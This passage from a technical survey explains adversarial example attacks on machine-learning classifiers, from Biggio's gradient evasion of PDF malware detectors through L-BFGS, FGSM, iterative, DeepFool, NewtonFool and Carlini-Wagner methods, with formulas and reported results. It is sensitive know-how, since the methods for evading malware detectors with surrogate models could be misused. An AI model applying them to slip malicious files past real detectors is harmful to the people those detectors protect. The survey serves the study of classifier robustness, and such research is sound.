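where d measures how much the attacker has changed. This is a fixed-budget attack with the classifier's score in place of the loss. An attacker could stop as soon as the score drops below zero, but the defender could then catch the file by moving the threshold slightly. Biggio and colleagues therefore push the score as low as the budget allows.

They list gradient descent, Newton's method, BFGS and L-BFGS as possible ways to solve the problem, and choose gradient descent. In outline, their algorithm is:

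```
x = x0
repeat:
    v = gradient of F at x, scaled to length 1
    x = x - alpha * v
    if d(x, x0) > d_max:
        move x back to the boundary of the allowed region
until F falls by less than epsilon in one step
```

F is the score g, with an optional extra term described below. The published stopping test is F(new) − F(old) < ε. Any downhill step would satisfy this, so the intended rule is presumably to stop when the decrease becomes small. Because the algorithm scales the gradient to length 1, every step covers the same distance α, however steep the score is.

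Biggio and colleagues considered two levels of access. With perfect knowledge, the attacker has the trained classifier and differentiates it directly. With limited knowledge, the attacker knows the features and the type of classifier but not its weights or training data. This attacker collects similar files, labels them by submitting them to the detector, and trains a surrogate classifier on them. The attacker then runs the algorithm on the surrogate and submits the resulting file to the real detector. Biggio and Roli describe this as the first experiment showing that adversarial examples can transfer from one model to another.

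### The gradient of a small network, and why it can vanish

The neural networks in the paper have one hidden layer. Each unit uses the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

δ_k = σ(v_k1·x1 + … + v_kd·xd + b_k)

h = w_1·δ_1 + … + w_m·δ_m + b

g = σ(h)

Here δ_k is the output of hidden unit k, and the v, w and b are weights and biases. The slope of the sigmoid is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), so the chain rule gives

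∂g/∂x_i = g(1 − g) · Σ_k w_k·δ_k(1 − δ_k)·v_ki.

This is the backward pass written out for two layers. The factor g(1 − g) comes from the output unit, and each δ_k(1 − δ_k) comes from a hidden unit. These factors are at most 0.25 and approach zero as a unit's output nears 0 or 1.

The attack therefore has trouble with files that the network classifies as malicious with near certainty. A step that lowers h from 9.2 to 8.2 is real progress towards the boundary, but it lowers g only from 0.9999 to 0.9997. Although the step is as long as any other, the decrease in g is so small that the stopping test may end the search. Minimising h instead would give the same direction, since the gradient of g is the gradient of h times g(1 − g), and the stopping test would then measure the much larger decrease in h. Hidden units with outputs near 0 or 1 could still make h flat.

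### Staying close to real benign files

A low score is not always reliable, because training shapes g only where there are training examples, and elsewhere the score can take almost any value. Gradient descent may move into such an empty region and stop at a local minimum where the score is still positive. If the attacker has only a surrogate, the surrogate and the real detector may also give different results there.

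Biggio and colleagues added a term that rewards closeness to known benign samples x_1, …, x_n:

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) · Σ_i exp(−d(x, x_i)/u)

The sum estimates how densely benign samples lie around x. The number u sets how far each sample's influence reaches, and λ sets the weight of the whole term, which is called the mimicry component after attacks that disguise malicious network traffic as normal traffic. With λ above zero, the search no longer takes the most direct route to a low score, so it may need more changes, but it is less likely to get stuck in an empty region.

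They illustrated the difference on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28 × 28 greyscale pixels. They attacked a linear SVM trained on 100 images to tell 3 from 7. The attack could change the 784 pixels by a total of 5,000 grey levels, equivalent to turning about 20 pixels from black to white, and each step changed them by 10 levels in total. After 500 steps without the mimicry term, the altered 3 only weakly resembled a 7, but the SVM reliably misclassified it. With λ = 10, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits. The demonstration used a single image and gives no success rate.

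### The PDF experiment

For the main test, Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious PDF files from a public collection and 500 benign ones from the web. They split these at random into training and test sets of 500 files each and averaged the results over five splits. Each feature was the number of times one of about 100 keywords appeared in a file's structure, capped at 100.

The attack could only increase the keyword counts, because adding an object to a PDF is easy but removing one can corrupt the file. The maximum number of keywords it could add, d_max, ranged from 0 to 50. Because counts are whole numbers, the algorithm could not follow the gradient exactly, so it picked the neighbouring set of counts whose change best matched the gradient and lowered F. The experiment measured how many malicious files each detector missed with its threshold set to wrongly flag 0.5% of benign files.

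Linear SVMs missed almost all the malicious files after 5 to 10 added keywords. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight, usually /Linearized. SVMs with an RBF kernel, a nonlinear similarity function, took more added keywords to evade. Neural networks appeared much more robust than either kind of SVM.

With limited knowledge, the attacker trained each surrogate on only 100 files, a fifth as many as were used to train the detector. Without the mimicry term, the evasion rate was only slightly lower than with perfect knowledge.

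The neural networks seemed strong mainly because of the flat regions described above, where the search stopped after a few steps on most malicious files. The mimicry term, with λ = 500, gave the search a usable slope and made evasion considerably more successful. With at most 50 benign files and a reach of u = 10, a benign file 50 keywords away would still contribute at least 0.067 to the term. Adding one keyword that brought the malicious file closer would lower F by about 0.007, many times the change it would cause in a sigmoid output close to 1. On linear SVMs, where plain gradient descent already took the best route, the same term made the attack less effective.

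Han and Rubinstein examined this kind of failure in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (2017). They varied γ, an RBF kernel setting that determines how quickly each training example's influence fades with distance. On a small two-feature dataset, SVMs with γ = 100 and γ = 10,000 both classified every test point correctly. Gradient descent moved two chosen points to the boundary of the first SVM. On the second, the points either moved away from the boundary or needed far more steps to reach it.

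Han and Rubinstein found the same pattern on handwritten digits and spam, where a small decrease in γ sharply raised the share of attacks that succeeded within 30 steps. They recommend a larger γ as a defence. This is sound advice against gradient descent on the raw score, but it does not show that adversarial examples are any further away. On problems with several classes, they got better results by following the gradient of a ratio of two class scores.

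### The smallest change that alters the answer

Szegedy and colleagues attacked larger networks, including AlexNet, which had won the 2012 competition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ICLR (2024), a leading machine learning conference, named their paper the runner-up for its first Test of Time award.

They chose a wrong class t for each image x and looked for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that would produce it, which is the targeted minimum-norm problem from the first section. An optimiser cannot use the condition class(x + δ) = t directly. The class either is t or it isn't, so the condition has no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with the network's loss for class t, which falls gradually as the network gives t a higher probability:

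minimise c·|δ| + loss(x + δ, t) subject to 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

The only remaining constraint is the box, so box-constrained L-BFGS applies. The constant c sets the weight of distance relative to the loss. The right value isn't known in advance, so the attack tries several and runs L-BFGS again for each, which makes it slow. If the loss were convex in the input, this procedure would solve the original problem exactly, but a deep network's loss is not convex, so the result is an approximation.

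### Which value of c gives the smallest distortion

Szegedy and colleagues write that they search for the minimum c that yields the target class. Taken literally, this would give poor results, because c multiplies the distance, so a smaller c weakens the penalty on distance and allows a longer perturbation.

The proof takes two lines. Let δ1 be the best perturbation for c1 and δ2 the best for a larger value c2, with losses L1 and L2. Neither can do worse than the other at its own price:

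c1·‖δ1‖ + L1 ≤ c1·‖δ2‖ + L2

c2·‖δ2‖ + L2 ≤ c2·‖δ1‖ + L1

Adding the inequalities cancels the losses and leaves (c2 − c1)·(‖δ2‖ − ‖δ1‖) ≤ 0. Since c2 is larger than c1, δ2 cannot be longer than δ1. But if c is too large, the perturbation becomes too short to change the class. The smallest distortion comes from the largest c for which the perturbation still changes the class.

The two-input network from the first section gives a numerical example of this. The starting input is (1, 1), which has a score of 1 and so belongs to class A, and the attacker wants class B. The table uses the squared L2 length as the distance and the logistic loss for class B, and leaves out the box constraint.

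| c | Length of best perturbation | Score afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.855 | −3.36 | class B |
| 1 | 0.482 | −1.46 | class B |
| 5 | 0.232 | −0.18 | class B |
| 6.5 | 0.196 | 0 | on the boundary |
| 10 | 0.144 | 0.26 | still class A |

As c approaches 6.5 from below, the perturbation's L2 length approaches 0.196, the minimum needed to reach the boundary. The literal minimum of c would be close to zero, where the perturbation is several times longer than necessary.

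"Minimum" would be correct if the constant multiplied the loss instead of the distance. Tabacof and Valle set the problem up that way in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) and look for the lowest constant C that still succeeds. Dividing the original objective by c shows that C is 1/c, so the lowest C corresponds to the highest c. Carlini and Wagner multiply the distance by c but avoid the problem by describing a search for whichever c gives the closest adversarial example. Wiyatno and colleagues also multiply the distance by c, but they describe increasing c until the attack succeeds, which is the wrong direction.

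Tabacof and Valle spell out the search:

1. Start with a very small C and double it until L-BFGS-B finds an image that the network assigns to the target class.
2. Take zero as the lower limit, since it always fails, and the successful value as the upper limit.
3. Try the midpoint. If it succeeds, make it the new upper limit, and if it fails, make it the new lower limit.
4. Repeat step 3 until the limits are almost equal, and return the last successful image.

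To save time, each run starts from the perturbation that the previous run found. Tabacof and Valle stored 15 pairs of corrections and allowed up to 150 iterations per run. They argued that the problem was small enough for L-BFGS-B, an optimiser that uses curvature. An attack on their networks had between 784 and 146,523 variables, far fewer than the hundreds of millions of weights in the largest networks of the time.

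Bisection works best if every attempt fails below a single value of C and succeeds above it. The proof above that a higher c never gives a longer perturbation holds only if each run finds the true minimum. L-BFGS may stop at a local minimum of a deep network's loss, so attempts can switch between success and failure more than once as C changes. The search still returns a valid adversarial example, but not necessarily the closest.

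### How small the changes were

Szegedy and colleagues report that they found a close adversarial example for every network and every image they tried. They measured distortion as the L2 length of the perturbation divided by √n, where n is the number of pixels. This gives the typical change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

Reducing the accuracy of six MNIST classifiers to zero on the training images took an average distortion of 0.058 to 0.14, depending on the classifier. A linear classifier with very strong weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, needed the most distortion but was also the least accurate, misclassifying 20% of ordinary test images. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units each misclassified only 1.64% of them but needed a distortion of only 0.058, or about 15 grey levels out of 255.

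On AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two levels on a 0–255 scale. The network classified all the altered photographs shown in the paper as ostriches, and Szegedy and colleagues state that they chose the examples at random. The gap between AlexNet and the MNIST network is smaller when measured by the L2 length of the whole perturbation, which was about 2.5 on AlexNet and 1.6 on the digit network, assuming that n counts the 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 image. The change to a photograph is spread over 192 times as many values as the change to a digit.

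*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) repeated the L-BFGS attack and reported somewhat larger distortions on MNIST. Against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, the average distortion was 0.089 over 900 examples, while Szegedy and colleagues had obtained 0.065 on a network of the same size. The networks were different, and each number is only an upper bound on the true minimum, so the gap may come from the networks, the search or both. On VGG16, a later ImageNet network, the average over 112 examples was 0.0107, so photographs again needed far smaller changes per pixel than digits did.

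### Noise, and examples that fool other networks

Szegedy and colleagues also fed the adversarial examples for each MNIST classifier to the other five, and compared the results with those from Gaussian noise. The table gives the percentage of training images that each classifier got wrong. The number after "linear" is the strength of the weight decay, and "100-100" and "200-200" are the sizes of the two hidden layers. The autoencoder classifier's first layer was trained to reproduce its input.

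| Images | Linear, 0.0001 | Linear, 0.01 | Linear, 1 | 100-100 | 200-200 | Auto-encoder | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Made for linear, 0.0001 | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.062 |
| Made for linear, 0.01 | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 | 0.1 |
| Made for linear, 1 | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 | 0.14 |
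| Made for 100-100 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 | 0.058 |
| Made for 200-200 | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 | 0.065 |
| Made for autoencoder | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 | 0.086 |
| With 0.1 of Gaussian noise | 5 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| With 0.3 of Gaussian noise | 15.6 | 11.3 | 22.7 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 0.3 |

Noise of 0.1 had almost no effect on any of the classifiers, although it was larger than most of the adversarial distortions. With noise of 0.3, about five times the adversarial distortion for the 100-100 network, that network's error rate was only 5%. With noise of 1, accuracy was 51%, although the digits were hardly readable.

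The transfer results are mixed. The linear classifier with the strongest decay misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images, so its error rates of 22.7% and 23.8% on adversarial examples made for other models are barely an increase. The two networks with hidden layers made no errors on unaltered training images, and their error rates on each other's adversarial examples were 6.6% and 20.3%. Those rates are clearly higher than noise of a similar size produced, but most of the examples did not transfer. The highest transfer rates came from examples made for the two linear classifiers that needed the largest distortions.

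These classifiers had all learned from the same images. To test whether this explained the transfer, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images and trained separate networks on each. A relatively large fraction of the adversarial examples still fooled networks trained on the other half, so the weakness did not come only from the particular training set.

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds. Tabacof and Valle tested how large these pockets are by adding noise to finished adversarial images, using 125 images for each of three classifiers and 100 random draws at each noise level. The images left the adversarial region completely only when the noise was considerably stronger than the original perturbation. The correctly classified originals were even more stable. Random noise is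 therefore unlikely to move an original image into a pocket, but an attacker who has reached one does not need to place the image very precisely.

### Training on a pool of adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues also used the attack to try to improve a network. They trained a 100-100 MNIST network on ordinary images mixed with a pool of adversarial examples, and kept replacing part of the pool with new ones. Its test error was below 1.2%. A network of that size reached 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

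The improvement appeared only when they supplemented the altered images with adversarial examples for the outputs of each layer, which they used to train the layers above. Examples for the higher layers seemed to help more than those for the input. The error rates were measured on ordinary test images, so they do not show whether the network had become harder to attack. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues judged that the method had not been practical, because every new example required a computationally intensive optimisation during training.

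### Confident errors and small changes

Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be as small as possible. Szegedy's group wanted to know how sensitive networks are, and the smallest change is the right way to measure that. But an attacker who can add 50 keywords has no reason to stop at ten if the other 40 make detection less likely. Biggio and Roli therefore prefer to set a limit on the changes, find the example within it that the model misclassifies most confidently, and plot the evasion rate as the limit increases.

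They add that minimal perturbations only support claims about an average level of change. That is true of the averages Szegedy and colleagues published, but the method can also give success rates. If a researcher records the smallest perturbation for every input, the share of inputs whose perturbation is below a given size is the success rate at that budget, and plotting these rates gives the same curve.

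The better argument for confident errors is that an example right on the boundary is fragile. The attack can fail if the threshold changes slightly or if the surrogate differs a little from the real detector. The transfer table is consistent with this, since the largest distortions transferred best. However, the distortions also came from different classifiers, so size may not be the only cause.

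Neither group explained its choice of optimiser in detail, but each choice suits the group's aim. An attacker who wants a confident error gains little from finding the exact minimum of the score. Any score far below the threshold will do, keyword counts must be whole numbers, and an attacker with a surrogate minimises only an estimate of the real score. Gradient descent also handles a distance limit easily, because it can take a step and then move the point back if it has gone too far. Moving the point back may undo the benefit of a step that relies on curvature, as clipping did in the earlier box-constraint example.

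Precision matters much more when the goal is to find the smallest change. If the optimiser stops early, the reported distortion is larger than the true minimum, which makes the network look more robust than it is. The search over c also needs accurate runs, since a failure at one value of c is informative only if the optimiser came close to the minimum for that value. L-BFGS was a natural choice for this, and Szegedy and colleagues had already used it to train their MNIST classifiers.

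## 2014 to 2017: attacks in one or a few steps

The L-BFGS attack found very small perturbations, but it ran a new optimisation for every value of c, and each run could take a hundred iterations or more. Between 2014 and 2017, researchers developed attacks that used far fewer gradients. In December 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues published the fast gradient sign method, which used only one.

### The best single step under a per-component limit

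The method starts from a linear approximation of the loss. If g is the input gradient at x, then for a small perturbation δ

loss(x + δ, y) ≈ loss(x, y) + g1·δ1 + … + gn·δn.

The attacker cannot change the first term and so has to make the sum as large as possible. An L-infinity limit allows each δi to take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the other components do. The attacker can therefore maximise each product separately, by setting δi to ε where gi is positive and to −ε where it is negative. This gives the whole attack in one line:

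x_adv = x + ε·sign(∇loss(x, y))

This is the first section's best perturbation for a linear score, with the input gradient in place of the weights. It takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

Because the method uses only the signs of the gradient, a pixel that barely affects the loss moves as far as the most influential one. This doesn't increase the perturbation's L-infinity norm, which measures only the largest change, but it raises the L2 norm to ε·√n, the most that an L-infinity limit of ε allows. An attacker with an L2 limit would instead move along the gradient itself.

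The step is exact for a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the step raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. They then tested the same step on other models, including maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. These tests included images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

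| Model | Data | ε | Error rate | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, rescaled | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

These perturbations are fairly large. A change of 0.25 to all 784 pixels of a digit has an L2 length of 7, while Szegedy's group had needed about 1.6 on one of their MNIST networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this size was acceptable because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the altered digits easily.

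### How far the linear argument holds

Goodfellow and colleagues took the attack's success as evidence that adversarial examples arise because networks behave too much like linear models. Designers choose ReLU and maxout units because nearly linear functions are easy to train, and they tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly in the steep, almost straight part of the curve. When Goodfellow and colleagues shifted one MNIST digit along the sign direction, the class scores changed almost linearly with ε, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. This counts against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small, isolated pockets.

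The sign attack also caused errors in a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored point. The network misclassified 55.4% of the attacked MNIST images, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test images.

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin objected that linearity is not enough to produce adversarial examples, and that the decision boundary must also be tilted so that it lies close to the data. For example, no change smaller than 0.5 per pixel can fool a linear classifier that separates all-black from all-white images by their average brightness, however many pixels there are. Many small changes can add up to fool a classifier only if it relies on directions in which the classes differ little.

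A second difficulty is that deep networks are only roughly linear, even close to an image. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) compared one-step and multi-step perturbations on Inception v3, an ImageNet network. Their average cosine similarity was 0.13, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 would mean perpendicular. Two random sign patterns of the same size would typically have a similarity of about 0.002 in absolute value, so the first gradient does give a useful direction. But most of the multi-step perturbation lay in other directions.

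If we ignore the box constraint, the two-input network from the first section shows how an attack that uses a single gradient can fail. At (0.4, 0.4) the second unit is off, the score is 4 and the gradient is (2, −2). The sign attack therefore lowers x1 and raises x2 by ε. Their sum stays at 0.8, so the second unit never switches on. The score falls to zero at ε = 1 and stays there for larger ε. Class B requires a negative score, so the attack fails at every ε. Raising both inputs by 0.8 would have changed the class to B.

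Tramèr and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs no extra gradient. Their attack first moves every component up or down at random by α, then computes the gradient and takes a signed step of the remaining ε − α. In the example, with ε = 0.8 and α = 0.4, one of the four possible random moves leads to (0.8, 0.8). The second unit is on at that point, so the signed step leads to (1.2, 1.2), which is in class B. On Inception v3, with a limit of 16/256, the random start raised the error rate from 69.6% to 80.0%.

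### Repeating the signed step

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, divided the signed step into many small ones and recomputed the gradient after each. They called this the basic iterative method:

x_next = Clip(x_now + α·sign(∇loss(x_now, y)))

If a pixel is more than ε from its original value or outside the range 0 to 255, clipping sets it to the nearest permitted value. Kurakin and colleagues set α to one grey level and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25·ε. They chose this rule by judgement, partly to keep the computation manageable. For ε = 16 it gives 20 steps, enough for a pixel to reach its limit and still reverse direction a few times.

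They also introduced a targeted version, which lowers the loss for the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them similar, so an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. The least likely class is usually very different from the correct one.

The same three researchers measured the effect of the extra steps in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary Inception v3 network on 50,000 images. Before the attack, the network classified about 78% of them correctly.

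| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Taking one step worked no better with a larger ε, presumably because the gradient at the original image is a poor predictor of the loss that far away. More surprisingly, the basic iterative method did hardly better than one step towards the least likely class. Extra steps helped much only when the attack also had a target.

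In a separate test on 1,000 images at ε = 16, the basic iterative method removed the correct class from first place on 78% of the images and from the top five on 76%. The attack seems to have succeeded completely on about three quarters of the images and made almost no progress on the rest. A loss that is flat or slopes the wrong way around the images where the attack failed would produce this pattern. The targeted version uses the loss for a different class, which could explain why it did not have this problem.

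The extra steps also made the examples more dependent on the exact network and pixels. Kurakin and colleagues tested examples that fooled one Inception v3 network on a second one, trained from a different random initialization. The second network misclassified 56% of the one-step examples, 46% of those from the basic iterative method, and 13% of those from the iterative least-likely-class method.

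In the earlier paper, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and classified the photographs. At ε = 16, printing and photographing restored the correct answer for 12.5% of the one-step examples, 40.4% of the basic iterative ones and 72.2% of the iterative ones aimed at the least likely class. They suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photography easily destroy. Extra steps help an attacker who has the weights and direct access to the input, but an attacker who lacks either may do better with a single step.

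### DeepFool: Newton–Raphson on the decision boundary

The sign attacks need a limit ε in advance. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, had introduced the year before the basic iterative method, looks instead for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. For two classes, it repeats the zero-finding Newton–Raphson step introduced earlier:

1. Compute the score s and its gradient ∇s at the current point.
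2. Move by −s·∇s/‖∇s‖².
3. Repeat until the class changes.
4. Multiply the total perturbation by 1.02, because the steps often end exactly on the boundary.

On the worked network, the first step from (1, 1) is about (0.038, 0.192), as calculated earlier. It lands exactly on the boundary because the score is linear there. The extra 2% lowers the score to −0.02, which changes the class to B. The perturbation then has an L2 norm of 0.200, compared with about 0.236 for the smallest successful sign step.

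DeepFool is greedy because each step moves toward the nearest point on the current approximation of the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee the smallest perturbation, and the method may also fail entirely. From (0.4, 0.4), the first step leads to (−0.6, 1.4), where the score is zero. Beyond that point both units are off and the gradient is zero, so the method has no direction to follow.

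With many classes, there is a boundary between the original class and each of the others. For every other class k, DeepFool computes the gap between its score and the original class's score, f_k − f_original, and the gradient of that gap, w_k. It estimates the distance to each boundary as |f_k − f_original|/‖w_k‖ and steps towards the nearest one, which may not belong to the class with the second-highest score. For example, if a class trails by 2 points and its gap has a gradient of length 10, the estimated distance to its boundary is 0.2. For a class that trails by 1 point with a gradient of length 2, the distance is 0.5.

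DeepFool needs only a different step formula for other norms. Under L-infinity, it moves every component by the same amount in the direction given by the sign of w_k, as the fast gradient sign method does, but it calculates that amount from the score gap.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the sign attack and L-BFGS on six networks. Each cell gives the perturbation's average L2 length as a percentage of the image's length, followed by the time per example. They ran the ImageNet tests on a graphics card and the others on a laptop.

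| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 20%, 110 ms | 100%, 20 ms | 25%, over 4 s |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 11%, 50 ms | 39%, 10 ms | 12%, over 2 s |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 2.3%, 1,100 ms | 12%, 180 ms | 2.4%, over 50 s |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 3.0%, 220 ms | 13%, 50 ms | 3.9%, over 7 s |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 0.27%, 510 ms | 3.5%, 50 ms | not tested |
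| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.19%, 800 ms | 4.7%, 80 ms | not tested |

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps and ran at least 30 times faster than L-BFGS. It also found slightly smaller perturbations, so L-BFGS had not reached the minimum it was meant to find.

The comparison with the sign attack is less fair, because the table uses the L2 norm and the sign step is designed for L-infinity. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured both attacks under L-infinity on the four smaller networks, DeepFool's perturbations were only two to three times smaller. They also gave the sign attack a single ε for each network, just large enough to fool that network on 90% of the images, so most images received a larger change than they needed. They could not aim for 100% because on some datasets the attack failed on some of the images however large ε was, as it does in the worked example.

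Later theory helps explain why so few steps are enough. Daniely and Schacham proved in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that, for most ReLU networks with random weights and narrowing layers, most inputs have an adversarial perturbation that gradient descent with small enough steps can find. The perturbation's length is about 1/√n times the input's, where n is the input dimension. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one gradient step is enough for many random two-layer networks.

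For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, 1/√n is 0.26%, close to the perturbation sizes DeepFool found on ImageNet. It is also close on CIFAR-10, at 1.8%, but on MNIST it is 3.6%, a fifth to a third of the measured sizes. The theorems do not specify constant factors or cover trained networks, so the agreement on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 may be partly luck.

### NewtonFool: one class instead of all of them

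DeepFool takes more computation as the number of classes grows, because every step needs a gradient for each class. With 1,000 classes, a step that tests all of them would take as much computation as roughly 500 ordinary input gradients. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool took ten times as long as the sign attack, so it evidently did not test all 1,000. Users can set the number of classes to test in CleverHans, a library of attacks, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016).

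Jang, Wu and Jha (2017), in *Objective Metrics and Gradient Descent Algorithms for Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, avoided this cost with an attack called NewtonFool. It considers only p, the probability that the network gives to the original class, and tries to push it down. If g is the gradient of p, the shortest step that should lower p by an amount d is

−d·g/‖g‖².

This is again a zero-finding step. Despite its name, NewtonFool never computes a second derivative. At each step it sets d to the smaller of two values:

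- p − 1/C, where C is the number of classes. Once p is below 1/C, some other class must have a higher probability.
- η·‖x‖·‖g‖, where x is the original image. This keeps the step no longer than a fraction η of the image's length. Jang and colleagues set η to 0.01.

The second limit is essential because of the flat regions that also hindered Biggio's attack. In a two-class network with a score of 9.2, lowering the score by 9.2 would reach the boundary, but the linear approximation of p gives a reduction of about 5,000. The limit prevents steps that large, so the attack needs more of them. From (1, 1) on the worked network, NewtonFool takes 14 steps to reach the boundary, while DeepFool takes one.

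Jang and colleagues tested the attack on 5,000 MNIST images and 1,200 traffic sign images from a dataset with 43 classes, and it succeeded on all of them. The average probability of the original class fell from 0.93 to 0.40 on the digits and from 0.90 to 0.25 on the signs.

In Jang and colleagues' tests on MNIST, NewtonFool took 1.5 to 2.9 seconds per image, depending on the digit, and was 1.4 to 3.3 times faster than DeepFool. On five of the six types of traffic sign they tested, it was 24 to 49 times faster than DeepFool. On the sixth, DeepFool averaged 119 seconds with a standard deviation of 1,097, so a few very slow runs probably dominated the average. The larger advantage on traffic signs would be expected if DeepFool computed 43 gradients per step and NewtonFool computed one. The fast gradient sign method was faster than both, at about 0.2 seconds, even though Jang and colleagues searched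 for the smallest successful ε on each image.

These times depend heavily on the software. Jang and colleagues' version of DeepFool took 3.5 to 7.6 seconds per MNIST image on a server with a graphics card. The original had taken about a tenth of a second on a laptop, although for a different network. The relative speeds may therefore differ in other implementations.

Jang and colleagues judged quality with measures from computer vision instead of the usual norms. The high-frequency part of the perturbation, which reflects changes to fine detail, was 7% to 20% smaller for NewtonFool than for DeepFool on every digit and sign. The two attacks changed the number of edges found by a standard detector by similar amounts. On a measure of local shape, the sign attack did better than NewtonFool on nine of the ten digits. NewtonFool thus matched DeepFool's quality with less computation, but the results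 do not show which attack comes closer to the minimum L2 perturbation.

### What each extra gradient bought

Gradient counts don't depend on the software used. The DeepFool figures assume ten classes whose gradients share one forward pass, and the L-BFGS figures assume Tabacof and Valle's limit of 150 iterations.

| Attack | Gradients per example | Approximate cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
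| Fast gradient sign | 1 | 2 |
| Basic iterative, ε = 16 | 20 | 40 |
| DeepFool, 10 classes | 10 per step, usually 1 or 2 steps | 11 to 22 |
| NewtonFool | 1 per step | 2 per step |
| L-BFGS | up to 150 or more for each value of c | 300 or more for each value of c |

When the size of the perturbation was limited, the first gradient step raised the error rate the most. Inception v3 misclassified about 22% of unaltered images. At ε = 16, one step towards the least likely class raised the error rate to about 70%. Tramèr and colleagues reached 86% with two steps, and Kurakin's group reached 99% with 20, so the last 13 percentage points took 18 more steps.

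DeepFool searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. On the Network in Network model, it took six times as long as the sign attack and produced perturbations with a fifth of the L2 length. L-BFGS took at least 45 times as long as DeepFool and did not find shorter ones. But DeepFool moves the image only just across the decision boundary, so the original class still scores almost as high as the new one, and the CleverHans report notes that the attack cannot target a chosen class. An attacker who wanted a particular wrong label, or a wrong label with high confidence, still needed a longer search.

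## 2016 to 2025: long first-order searches replace L-BFGS

DeepFool needed only a few steps, but it could not aim for a chosen class. Carlini and Wagner accepted a far longer search in return for targeted examples as close to the original as possible. They kept the 2013 approach of minimising a weighted sum of distance and error:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ) subject to 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

Here f is zero or negative exactly when the network outputs the target class t. The constant c multiplies the error instead of the distance, so the attacker wants the smallest c that succeeds. Carlini and Wagner changed the error measure, the handling of the box constraint and the optimiser, and their attack no longer needed L-BFGS-B.

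### Seven ways to measure the error

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_k))

Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of f in 1,000 test cases, trying 20 values of c for each and running 10,000 steps per value. That is 200,000 gradients per example, or 400,000 passes counting forward and backward separately. The table gives their results on MNIST for randomly chosen target classes.

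| Objective | Success rate | Average L2 length of successful perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, the usual training loss | 100% | 4.35 |
| Highest other probability minus the target's | 44% | 3.22 |
| Smoothed version of that difference | 44% | 3.47 |
| 0.5 minus the target's probability | 55% | 4.03 |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 |
| Highest other logit minus the target's | 100% | 3.47 |
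| Smoothed version of that difference | 100% | 3.53 |

(The fifth formula as printed takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive, so its exact form is uncertain.)

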